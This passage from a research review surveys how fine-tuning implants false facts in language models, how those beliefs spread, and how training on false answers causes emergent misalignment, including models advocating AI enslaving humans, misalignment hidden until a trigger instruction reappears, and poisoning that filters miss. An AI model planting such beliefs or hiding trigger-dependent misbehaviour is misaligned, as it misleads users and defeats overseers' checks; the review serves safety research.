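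Slocum and colleagues attribute the problem to narrow training data. If thousands of documents are all about one drug, a general bias toward that drug helps the model predict them. The bias also shows up in the model's activations. The researchers ran a small Qwen model on 2,000 samples of ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in its activations. Many of the words they decoded from this difference were related to the implanted fact, although the web text was not. When they added more of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, it wrote text that resembled the synthetic documents.

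Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced unprompted mentions of the implanted subject. Putting a tag in front of each synthetic document reduced them further, because the model learns to bring up the subject after seeing the tag, which users' questions don't contain. Together, these measures almost eliminated the model's ability to name what it had learned when asked directly. The final models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

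Other ways to reduce the mentions had drawbacks. Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 reduced them a lot but weakened belief in the fact. Adding more web pages to the 8,000 documents made the subject less prominent in the activations and preserved belief, but it required much more computing power. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the web pages worked only when it was very strong, and even then it worked less well than the tag. Including the tag in the loss weakened belief, especially on questions about the fact's consequences.

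The wording of the documents also matters. Models often revealed the implanted fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, but struggled to identify it when asked more general questions. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text does, and the researchers recommend avoiding such language. Sun's team measured a different kind of surprise, since a document can call a fact surprising even if it isn't surprising to the model. The experiments with synthetic documents compared training recipes, so they don't show whether models mention implausible facts more often than plausible ones.

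### When the new fact should change other answers

Slocum's team measured useful spread in three ways. They gave the model practical tasks, with tools and realistic requirements, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a recipe. They asked about a direct consequence of the new fact without mentioning the fact. They also asked for rough estimates of quantities that would differ if the fact were true.

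Except with egregious facts, models trained on synthetic documents usually applied the false version in the practical tasks, which look nothing like the training documents. The false facts also affected answers about consequences and numerical estimates, sometimes several steps removed from the fact itself. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. A persuasive prompt spread the facts in much the same way, but targeted editing mostly did not.

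The results for the four classes of fact need careful reading:

- **Events after the cutoff** look easy to spread, but the original model's answers already leaned towards the false versions.
- **Events before the cutoff and subtle falsehoods** are better evidence of spread, because the model's training data contradicts them. The models used these facts consistently in practical tasks.
- **Egregious facts** spread least reliably to practical tasks. However, the models also stated them less often when asked directly, and a model can't apply a fact that it has not accepted.

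Testing whether plausibility itself affects spread would require comparing facts that the model accepts equally strongly after training. The appendix's correlations between prior plausibility and final belief do not help, because all five tests cover only the fact itself or a text that states it. The facts also differ in how much follows from them, since far more depends on the law of gravity than on a golfer's contract. The LessWrong study of Llama-3 models tested implied statements, but its larger model showed clear spread for only one fact in three.

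The variety of the training documents had a clearer effect than the plausibility of the facts. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of different prompts used to generate their 40,000 documents from one to 20,000. With one prompt, the documents were all paraphrases of the universe context. More variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved results on practical tasks, consequences and numerical estimates.

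The researchers conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact broadly with what it already knows. Some of the improvement may have a simpler cause. Thousands of different prompts about baking at 450°F will probably produce a few documents on kitchen safety or oven repairs that nearly answer the "indirect" questions, leaving the model fewer inferences to make. Something besides varied subject matter also helps, since plain expository text that stated the claims directly worked less well than synthetic documents, even when the researchers matched the total amount of text.

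Varied text does not necessarily increase both kinds of spread. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, texts that spelled out the consequences of a strange claim reduced priming somewhat, though less than stepping-stone rewriting did. The researchers included these texts because priming might reflect a failure to learn what follows from a claim. The modest reduction gives this idea some support, but they measured only the spread of a keyword, not whether the model drew the right conclusions.

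### Do weakly held facts spread further?

The evidence on priming points the other way, if it bears on the question at all. Keyword probability measures how surprising a word is in its context, which is different from how unsure the model is about a proposition. The last word of a shuffled text is surprising even though the text makes no claim. Even in a proper sentence, "vermilion" can be improbable because the model is sure that bananas are yellow, because it would normally call the colour "red", or because it expected the sentence to end differently. Entropy is a closer measure of prior uncertainty, but it predicted priming less well than keyword probability did.

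The threshold of one in a thousand suggests that uncertainty could even protect against priming. If a model divides its probability evenly among 50 colours that people might associate with joy, each gets 2%, which is 20 times the threshold. There would have to be more than 1,000 equally likely answers for each to fall below it. A model that is almost certain of one answer leaves very little probability for the rest, so a new answer is more likely to fall below the threshold. By this reasoning, a text that contradicts a firm belief should prime more than one that answers a question the model was unsure about. Sun's team did not test this, and real distributions are uneven, so a rare colour could still fall below the threshold when the model is unsure.

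It is also unclear how far the threshold applies to synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Sun's models were trained on one short text, repeated a few dozen times at most, while Slocum's were trained on 40,000 documents about each fact. After the first few thousand, the model no longer gives 450°F a low probability as the temperature for baking a cake, so the narrowness of the data may matter more than the fact's initial probability.

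Plausible facts scored higher on useful spread, but a new fact can be plausible even when the belief it replaces is strong. A model can be confident that Dustin Johnson joined LIV Golf even though it would have been plausible for him to refuse. The model is least likely to have a firm earlier belief about events after its training cutoff, but its answers about those events already leaned towards the false version before fine-tuning. The higher scores for plausible facts could therefore come from their plausibility, from the model accepting them more fully, or from answers that fine-tuning never had to change.

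## What happens when a model is trained to say what it disbelieves?

Training a model to state things it disbelieves can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, even when the false statements are harmless. The effect seems to grow with the strength of the disbelief, but researchers have not established why.

Early evidence of this kind of side effect came from harmful training data. In early 2025, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. Its replies to ordinary questions then included violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. This effect, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in general, is called emergent misalignment. Training on bad medical advice or risky financial advice also causes it. Developers rarely use such material, so *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested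 training on answers that were false but harmless.

### Five grades of wrong answer

The researchers used school mathematics problems and questions about trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write confident wrong answers and then rewrite each one three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each version was, and the researchers sorted the answers by rating into five grades. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, a small Qwen model gave Madrid in a grade 1 answer, London in grade 3 and the Gulf of Mexico in grade 5.

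They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers of one grade in one subject at a time, without the instructions that had produced those answers. Before fine-tuning, they gave the model multiple-choice questions and compared the probability it assigned to a wrong answer of each grade with the probability it assigned to the right answer. This comparison measures the prior plausibility of the wrong answers, not the model's prior uncertainty.

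The researchers measured misalignment by asking the fine-tuned models two sets of questions unrelated to the training. One was the standard set for emergent misalignment, which includes asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. The other came from work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment rose with prior disbelief, with correlations above 0.8 on the standard questions and above 0.7 on the AISI questions.

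A correlation of 0.8 across five grades is very imprecise (95% interval −0.28 to 0.99). The agreement between subjects is more convincing, and the researchers also repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result, because its scores on tests of knowledge and other abilities mostly held up.

### One false fact at a time

Developers do update individual facts in a model, though nobody would normally train one on thousands of deliberately wrong answers. For a second experiment, the researchers collected 20 candidate facts and used a truth probe to check whether the original model believed the true version of each. Twelve passed, including the result of the Brexit referendum, Germany's legalisation of cannabis and which ocean is the largest. The other eight concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff.

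For each fact, they wrote 120 questions that did not assume either version. One asked whether a phone plan with EU roaming would work on a trip from London to Paris. A model then answered the questions under three kinds of system prompt:

- **True:** the prompt described the real events.
- **Instructed-false:** the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, on the basis that Remain had won the referendum, and never to acknowledge that this was false.
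- **Immersive-false:** the prompt described a world in which Remain had won, along with the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

The researchers removed these prompts before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only questions and answers. They also discarded any false answer that hinted at the truth.

All the models trained on instructed-false data stated the false fact when asked. They differed in their surviving belief, which is how strongly a model still represents the original fact as true after training on a false one. The researchers calculated it from truth-probe scores:

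surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. A large positive value means that the model still represents the true version as true. A value of zero or below means that the false version has taken its place. The same calculation before training gives the prior belief.

Models that kept more of their original belief were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on the standard questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions. The first figure appears to leave out the Pluto fact, which did not fit the pattern. With about a dozen facts, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.85 to 0.99 and 0.32 to 0.94, respectively. Models trained on the true versions gave no more misaligned answers than the original model.

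The immersive data implanted the false facts more deeply, pushing surviving belief below zero in most models. Models trained on it were also less misaligned than those trained on the other data, for all twelve facts on the standard questions and for eleven on the AISI questions. The exception was a fact about mitochondria, for which both kinds of data produced equally misaligned models. The difference in misalignment was large for the fact about the largest ocean but almost zero for some news items, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

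Surviving belief doesn't fully explain why the two kinds of data produced different amounts of misalignment. Among models trained on immersive data, misalignment still rose with surviving belief (r = 0.80), but more slowly than among models trained on the other kind. So two models with the same surviving belief could differ in misalignment depending on how they had learned the false fact.

We also learn less about prior belief from these results than from the graded experiment. The researchers could measure surviving belief only after training, and they did not report how well the prior alone predicted misalignment. They had also excluded every fact the model did not already believe, so the experiment can't show whether training on a false answer does any harm when the model doesn't already believe the true one.

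### A gap between saying and believing

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from what they call internal inconsistency, a gap between what the model says and what it represents as true. In the single-fact experiment, for example, a model says that Remain won, but the probe still gives higher scores to statements that Leave won.

The measurements conflict in the graded experiment. After training, the models' own answers were about as wrong as the ones they had trained on, although their multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth, as the explanation predicts. But the truth probe was worse at distinguishing wrong answers of the trained grade from true ones, and it got worse as the answers became more wrong. By this measure, the most misaligned models had moved furthest towards accepting the falsehoods, whereas in the single-fact experiment the most misaligned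 models had kept the most belief in the truth.

The researchers count any disagreement among the model's answers, its multiple-choice probabilities and the probe as inconsistency. This broad definition lets the explanation fit both results, but also makes it harder to disprove.

Part of the conflict could come from the probe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that emergent misalignment substantially rotates the direction that separates true from false statements. In Llama 3.3 70B, the directions before and after training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, where 1 would mean no rotation. The researchers therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

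With these probes, they compared a misaligned model, trained on bad medical advice, with models trained to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The role-playing models stated false beliefs from their figures' times, but the probe scores for those beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. When challenged, the models defended 14% of those beliefs. The misaligned model's scores rose by 0.28 for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them, and it defended 56% of a broader set of false claims.

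If saying things it disbelieves were enough to misalign a model, the role-playing models should be badly misaligned too. Sturgeon and colleagues did not test that prediction, because they compared the models' beliefs rather than their general misbehaviour. Their results do suggest that a misaligned model partly believes some of the terrible things it says, even if it disbelieved the data that misaligned it.

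### What else could explain the pattern?

Answers graded as more wrong are also more absurd. The claim that the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico is less believable than the claim that it is in London, but it also reads more like a joke or a deliberate lie. The grades are rough too, since there is no obvious reason London should be two grades worse than Madrid.

In an earlier OpenAI experiment, reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on obviously or subtly incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. On average, the subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than the obvious ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that worse errors cause more misalignment, because the scoring treated absurd replies as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors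 gave more of them. GPT-4o had also written both sets of answers on request, so it may have disbelieved even the subtle ones.

The OpenAI researchers attribute emergent misalignment to personas, or characters the model can adopt. They found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that corresponds to a toxic character. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models suppressed them. Disbelief could matter here too, because a model can identify an answer as typical of a dishonest character only if it represents that answer as wrong. The gap after training might then result from the new character rather than cause the bad behaviour.

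Another possibility is surprise, since training makes larger updates on answers to which the model assigns low probability. The relevant evidence comes from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset, Obvious Lies, pairs 6,000 trivia questions with confident wrong answers, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues reused the questions. During training, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues kept an instruction to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully. This is called inoculation prompting, and it gives the model an innocent reason for the wrong answers.

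Without the instruction, the trained models behaved normally on standard tests. When the researchers put the instruction back, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if a Qwen model had written them. In two other models, misalignment rose as the training answers became less probable to the model. All of the training answers were deliberate falsehoods, so surprise may have an effect separate from that of falsehood. In the graded experiment, the least believable answers were probably also the most surprising, and the results can't separate the two.

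Dubiński's team also trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers with written reasoning, which typically included a statement that the user wanted an incorrect answer. With the instruction back in place, 3.1% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 6.3% after training on the same data without the reasoning. A gap between words and beliefs does not easily explain this difference, because the answer is openly treated as false in the reasoning. An innocent explanation for saying something false may matter more than whether the model believes it.

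The comparison of instructed and immersive data has a different weakness. Answers written by a model whose system prompt told it to be incorrect might carry traces of dishonesty, even though neither dataset included the system prompts. A classifier based only on which words occurred told the two kinds of answer apart 89% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 60% on a fact it had not seen, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so any general trace must be subtler than word choice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which uses no answers from another model, so such traces can't explain every case of emergent misalignment.

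The correlation across facts also doesn't show the direction of causation. Training might first make a model generally dishonest, and it could then state a falsehood while still representing the truth. Comparing two datasets about the same fact is closer to a controlled experiment, but the datasets differ in more than how deeply they implant the fact.

Superficial features of training data can also change the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report that models seemed to recover rapidly from misalignment after a little corrective training, but that controlling for response length removed most of this effect. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues kept their instructed and immersive answers to similar lengths, so length is unlikely to explain any difference between the two.

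They trained only on questions and answers, using LoRA, and did not try synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Like the immersive method, SDF might cause little misalignment when the model comes to believe the fact. By the same reasoning, egregious facts would be riskier, because models trained on cubic gravity can often still identify it as false. But the format of the data could change the outcome. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that format significantly affects how well misaligning data works, and that models gave more evil answers to questions that lay closer to the training data in the original model's representations.

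### Other models and other harmless data

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only Qwen and Gemma models, and models vary greatly in how easily they become misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that training on insecure code consistently misaligned only 2 of 12 open models. The models learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could prevent the misalignment.

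Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Training on the dataset that contained wrong mathematics answers produced, on average across the eight models, no misaligned answers to the standard questions, compared with the 60% in Qwen3.6-27B. Their learning rate was a fifth of the one used for Qwen3.6-27B, which may partly explain the difference.

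The same dataset did increase deception, by 31% of the largest possible increase. The standard questions may therefore miss some of the harm from false data. But the deception test compares answers with known facts, so it may partly measure a habit of giving wrong answers. One of the eight models, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed after training on any dataset.

Emergent misalignment doesn't always require false or harmful data. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), a LessWrong post by Jonathan Bostock, describes fine-tuning a GPT model on harmless but scatological answers. Domingues and colleagues list this among the experiments that have produced emergent misalignment. If the answers were crude but not false, disbelief can't explain the result.

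Training on appropriate advice can also cause misalignment, though of a narrower kind. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on examples where keeping or sharing data is good practice, such as preserving research data so that others can reproduce a study. This made the models more likely to recommend the same for private data, such as that of a mobile app's users. Misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31% on privacy questions, but stayed below 1% on the standard questions for emergent misalignment.

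### What content filters miss

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran two content filters on their data for seven of the facts. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged at most 2.2% of the answers in any false dataset. GPT-4o, which they asked to rate each answer for harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Most of the datasets had no flagged answers. Both filters could detect openly harmful material, flagging 76% and 96% of a set of bad medical advice. Llama Guard also flagged almost half of a set of prudent financial advice, so its flags partly reflected the topic.

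An answer that assumes Britain is still in the EU contains nothing harmful, so this is not really a malfunction. Such data is difficult to screen because a filter would have to account for what the model believes.

The researchers also tried persona vectors, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty or sycophancy. When the original model processed the training data, the false versions scored higher than the true ones for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the scores did not reliably predict which false version would cause more misalignment. Sycophancy was the only trait that scored clearly higher in the instructed data for every fact, and the researchers suspect that this reflects the instruction to assert the claim without qualification.

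After training, the misalignment was broad enough for standard tests to detect. Misalignment would be harder to detect in the models trained on Obvious Lies, because they passed those tests until the original instruction reappeared.

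## Are facts that rest on contested categories easier to change?

Facts that rest on contested categories might be easier to change, but no known study has tested this properly. When a category is contested, a model's training text contains both answers, so a little fine-tuning could switch the model from one to the other, and facts that depend on the category might change too. The closest experiments have conflicting results, and most of them put new text in the prompt instead of changing the weights.

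Pluto is a good example. Astronomers called it a planet until 2006, when they adopted a new definition that made it a dwarf planet, and some planetary scientists still reject that definition. A model has therefore been trained on a great deal of text that calls Pluto a planet and a great deal that doesn't, and it has also learned Pluto's size, orbit and moons. If the two answers are evenly balanced, the model's uncertainty comes from conflicting evidence rather than a lack of it, so the belief is more like an estimate based on 20 heads in 40 coin tosses than one based on a single head in two.

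However, a model can still be confident about a contested fact. The two answers appear in different contexts, so a model can learn, with high confidence in both, that Pluto was a planet in a 1995 textbook and is a dwarf planet now. When a dispute is unresolved, the model may be equally confident that the answer depends on the definition.

In the toy model of training, an old answer that still has a probability of 30% reaches even odds four times as fast as an answer that starts at 1%. Any other answer that starts at 30% would move just as fast, so this is an effect of prior plausibility. The dispute itself makes a fact easier to change only if a contested fact moves faster than a settled one with the same starting probability, and no known study makes that comparison. If evidence weight protects beliefs during fine-tuning, a long-running dispute could even make a fact harder to change.

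Changing a contested classification would also probably change little else. If Pluto is a planet, the solar system has at least nine planets, but Pluto's mass and orbit stay the same. People can keep arguing about a classification partly because few observable facts depend on it.

### Facts that have changed before

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, compared disputed facts with settled ones. They built 694 disputed questions from Wikipedia's articles on controversial subjects, using places where one editor had replaced a word and another had changed it back. They also collected 2,495 changing facts, which people had edited more than once on the open database Wikidata, and 2,500 static facts with no edits. They gave three 7-billion-parameter models a passage supporting one answer and counted how often a model switched to that answer.

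| Kind of fact | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78% | 71% | 61% |
| Changing | 61% | 52% | 45% |
| Disputed | 64% | 63% | 60% |

All three models switched less often on disputed facts than on static ones, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, though the difference in Qwen2 was only two points. For changing facts in Llama-2, prior uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the model's answers before it saw the passage, had no correlation with how far the passage moved those answers (r = 0.003). The number of past edits had a modest negative correlation (r = −0.27). In the keynote *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026), one of the study's researchers, calls a fact's history of change the most consistent sign that a model will resist new text.

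The comparison has two weaknesses. First, without a passage, the models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and changing questions correctly, so they often had no correct belief for the passage to overturn. The static facts may have been easy to change because the models didn't know them. Second, the groups started from different probabilities. Before reading the passage, the models gave its answer a lower probability for disputed and changing facts than for static ones. This also counts against the premise that a dispute leaves both answers probable. Marjanović and colleagues infer that disputed and changing facts would also take more effort to change in the weights, but they did no training.

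In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found the reverse for facts that change over time. They kept only facts that a model already answered correctly and with high confidence, which comes closer to holding the prior fixed. They then asked the model to imagine a different answer and checked whether it used that answer. Four of six models used the new answer most often for facts that change, such as which team a footballer plays for. Falcon, for example, used it for 61% of these facts but 45% of permanent facts with a single right answer. The original LLaMA model showed the opposite pattern, with 59% for facts that change and 72% for the permanent ones.

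The study used permanent facts with several right answers, such as the neighbours of a country, as a control. If having several answers in the training text made a fact easy to change, these facts should have been easy to change too. In Falcon, the figure was only 38%, and in two of the other three models these facts were about as hard to change as those with one answer. Models may instead learn which kinds of fact change over time. A simple classifier trained on a model's activations was usually over 80% accurate at telling these kinds from permanent ones, even for kinds absent from its training data.

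Neither study establishes how easily fine-tuning would change a model's belief about Pluto's category. Astronomers reclassified Pluto by changing a definition, not because of an event in the world such as a footballer's transfer. Instructing a model to imagine something may also lead it to role-play.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models a list of 100 statements about fictional or invented things, then asked whether a true statement on the same subject was true, false or neither. The typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about city locations that it had previously accepted when the list was about invented cities, but about a quarter or less when it was about familiar fictional places such as Bikini Bottom. The models' internal representations looked much steadier.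 When the researchers retrained a truth probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled true, it typically reversed its classification of less than 8% of the true statements.

The researchers then looked for themes among the abandoned statements. They found borderline categories, such as "A violin is a string", in 12 of the 21 models and places with a disputed political classification in six. Both themes fit the hypothesis, but rare or obscure concepts turned up in 15 models, so a lack of evidence may matter at least as much. This analysis was exploratory and used a language model to propose the themes. Dies and colleagues leave a direct test of disputed claims to future research.

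### Pluto among twelve facts

The fact about Pluto was one of twelve that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used to study misalignment after training on a single falsehood. It was the only one that didn't fit their pattern, because the model became more misaligned than its remaining belief in the truth predicted. It also had one of the largest differences in misalignment between instructed and immersive data on the standard questions.

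The gap seems to depend on whether a fact is a textbook fact or a news item, rather than on whether it is contested. It was wide for Pluto, which is a textbook fact, but also for mitochondria and the largest ocean, which are not contested. So although a small change to the Pluto fact had unusually large effects elsewhere, this may not support the hypothesis.

One exception among twelve facts is also easily explained by chance. If each fact had a 5% chance of falling outside its expected range, at least one of twelve independent facts would do so 46% of the time. The probe could also have given a misleading result. A model trained on many sincere statements that Pluto is a planet might represent the old claim as partly true, or as true of an earlier time. The measured gap between the true and false versions would then be small even if the model had no uncertainty about Pluto's current status.

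Whatever the cause, the result concerns a side effect, not how easily the belief changed. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues give no separate figures for how much of the belief about Pluto survived, and they do not state the false claim, which was presumably that Pluto had regained its status as a planet.

Their screening shows that a fact can be contested without the model being unsure of it. Before training, the truth probe ranked true statements above false ones at least 75% of the time for every fact they kept, including the one about Pluto, and 40% of the time or less for the facts they rejected.

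### What a new category should change

The second half of the hypothesis is that changing something's category also changes other beliefs. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) tested this with uncontested categories in *TAXI*. They made 976 edits that moved something into the wrong category, such as reclassifying a cobra as a dog, and asked multiple-choice questions about the edited subject's properties. A model that accepts the cobra edit should conclude that cobras bark. They edited Llama-2 7B by fine-tuning, by the targeted method ROME and by a statement in the prompt, and gave the same kind of questions to 19 people.

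| Share correct | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 98% | 78% | 100% | not tested |
| Properties that should change | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Properties that should stay the same | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Fine-tuning almost always changed the category, but the model's answers about the properties that should have changed with it were no better than chance. This fine-tuning used only the bare claim, however, and training on varied synthetic documents has since made implanted facts generalize much further.

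Edits to less typical members of a category carried over to their properties slightly better. With ROME, models got 45% of the changed properties right for atypical members, such as the Pekingese among dogs, and 40% for typical ones, such as the Labrador. The typical names appear about ten times as often in a large collection of web text, so a category may be slightly easier to change when there is less evidence for it. With the prompt, the difference was one percentage point.

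Powell and colleagues chose categories where people agree on what should follow from an edit, but people rarely agree on this when the category is contested. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, explain why the right consequences of an edit are often undefined. One of their examples is the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't determine which.

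Making Pluto a planet again creates the same problem. Astronomers might have exempted Pluto for historical reasons, which would make nine planets. They might have loosened the definition, in which case Eris, a dwarf planet of similar size, should also qualify and there would be more than nine. Or Pluto might have turned out to meet the 2006 definition, which would change what the model should believe about its orbit. Marking "nine" as the only right answer tacitly assumes the first case.

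The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is weak evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of this evidence depends on how many unseen objects one thinks there are, and reasonable observers can disagree about that. Similarly, the implications of calling Pluto a planet depend on what the model takes "planet" to mean. The size of a change can also be unclear even when its direction is clear. For example, learning that an animal is a vertebrate should affect the probability that it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much.

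Many edits also lack the context needed to settle their meaning. For example, people can't assess the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck until they agree on what "paycheck to paycheck" means, and an edit that states only the claim gives no definition or source. Synthetic document fine-tuning partly avoids this problem because the universe context describes the world in which the claim is true.

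Hase and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on noisy sentences built from Wikidata so that they could compare it with a clear standard, which was what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after each edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the ideal ones. But the researchers could calculate this standard only because they had defined the evidence in advance, and people who dispute a category often disagree about what should count as evidence.

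### Fine-tuning on disputed opinions

Political and moral questions are the clearest cases where the training text contains both answers. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) provide the best evidence that a little fine-tuning on one topic can shift a model's answers on many others. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions, written in dry academic prose with either a left-wing or a right-wing slant. The answers were factually defensible and kept to economics, but the models shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and even holiday planning. Their answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

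The effect was larger in GPT-4.1, where the average shift across subjects was 0.17 to the left and 0.19 to the right, than in a smaller Gemma model, where it was 0.09 and 0.04. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved the leftward shift, and a clear rightward shift remained in only two of ten subjects. Five example answers in a prompt moved the model about as far as fine-tuning did on economics, but usually less on other subjects.

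Some of this spread can't come from reasoning from one belief to another, because the right-trained models also preferred to turn right at a fork and to stir clockwise. The researchers suggest that a model infers what sort of person would write the training answers and then answers other questions as that person would.

The spread does not require a real dispute either. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 pseudoscientific answers about food safety, it became much more credulous about subjects from medicine to the weather. The model also got worse at math, so some of the change may reflect general damage. A fair test would need a settled question with equally mild training answers.

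*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares two ways of training models on disputed topics. Models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted most on direct political questions and less on distantly related ones, but the training still affected a practical task that tests for gender bias. Models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed their sentiment on those subjects, but not their behaviour in practical tasks or their answers to loosely related questions. The paper concludes that stated preferences carry over to behaviour more readily than beliefs implanted as facts.

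That contrast seems to conflict with the oven software and recipes that models produced after training on false baking facts. Perhaps a belief about baking temperature has more definite consequences for what a model writes than a more negative view of factory farming does. The two kinds of training also differed in subject and format, and format alone can make a large difference. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on short reactions to everyday events, each written as if by someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as that they are incapable. In one Llama model, the trained belief became 22 points more common in answers to other parts of a questionnaire when the reactions were the model's own replies, but only 11 points more common when the same sentences appeared as examples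 on a therapy worksheet. Two other models showed a similar difference. These beliefs were about the self rather than public disputes, but the results suggest that training on political conversations could have a larger effect than training on documents, even if both expressed the same opinion.

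## Which beliefs are most exposed to deliberate tampering?

Obscure facts appear to be the easiest to corrupt, but well-known facts can be corrupted too. An attacker who plants enough false text in a model's training data can make it name the wrong capital of France. Researchers call this poisoning. The model's prior belief probably affects how much false text the attacker needs, and defenders can use it as a baseline when they check the model after training. But a model can pass that check on a fact and still make wrong decisions that involve it.

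### Flipping common knowledge

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested how well common knowledge survives poisoning during continual pretraining, in which a developer updates a model by resuming its original next-token training on new text. The researchers paired established facts, many from a standard trivia collection, with wrong but plausible answers, such as okapi instead of zebra or Marseille instead of Paris. The training text presented these claims in five styles, from social media posts to academic prose. They trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 52 of the facts and varied the share of the text that was false.

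The paper has two versions with quite different results. In the last column of the table, a positive number means the model favoured the true answer.

| False share of training text | Flipped answers, 2025 version | False answers, 2026 version | Average preference at the last layer, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21–28% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | Over 60% in most models | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | 79–91% | Over 55% | −4.5 |
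| 100% | 79–91% | Over 55% | −7.3 |

According to the 2026 version's summary, more than 55% of answers flipped when false text made up 50% to 100% of the training data, but in its results the rate is that high only at 90% and above. A workshop abstract of *Layer of Truth* makes the stronger claim that "minimal poisoned exposure" is enough, which is hard to reconcile with 5–9% of answers flipping at 10% false text. Even 10% isn't minimal, since it gave each fact up to 23,000 tokens of false text in runs of at most about 12 million tokens.

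Answers often flipped between one checkpoint and the next, but the underlying beliefs may have changed gradually. The researchers saved the model only at intervals, so they could not pinpoint when a flip began. A model's preferred answer also changes as soon as its log-odds cross zero, even if they have been falling steadily for some time.

To see where the wrong answers arose, the researchers used a logit lens, which reads each layer's activations as if they were the final output. At shares of 50% or more, the preference for the wrong answer appeared mainly from about layer 25 of 36 onwards. The 2025 version also described a fact that went wrong as early as layer 9, but in the 2026 version only the late switch to the wrong answer held across questions. The researchers conclude that the earlier layers largely keep the correct belief. But the average preference in the middle layers was close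 to zero, so the lens may detect little there either way.

Copying activations from a healthy checkpoint into the corrupted model, called patching, reversed up to 56.8% of the flips. This is more useful for diagnosis than for repair, since a developer who has a healthy checkpoint could use that instead.

Neither version tests whether the model's prior preference predicted which facts would flip. The closest result is a correlation of −0.58, in the smallest model, between the baseline preference for the true answer and the largest shift that patching produced. That result concerns repair rather than corruption. Part of the correlation could also arise simply because the shift is calculated by subtracting the baseline preference.

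Tian and Rizoiu (2026) provide a better clue in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 1,000 statements per fact, the models ranked the false capital above the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. With 500, the smallest model still ranked the true capital first in 15 of 33 combinations of country and training run.

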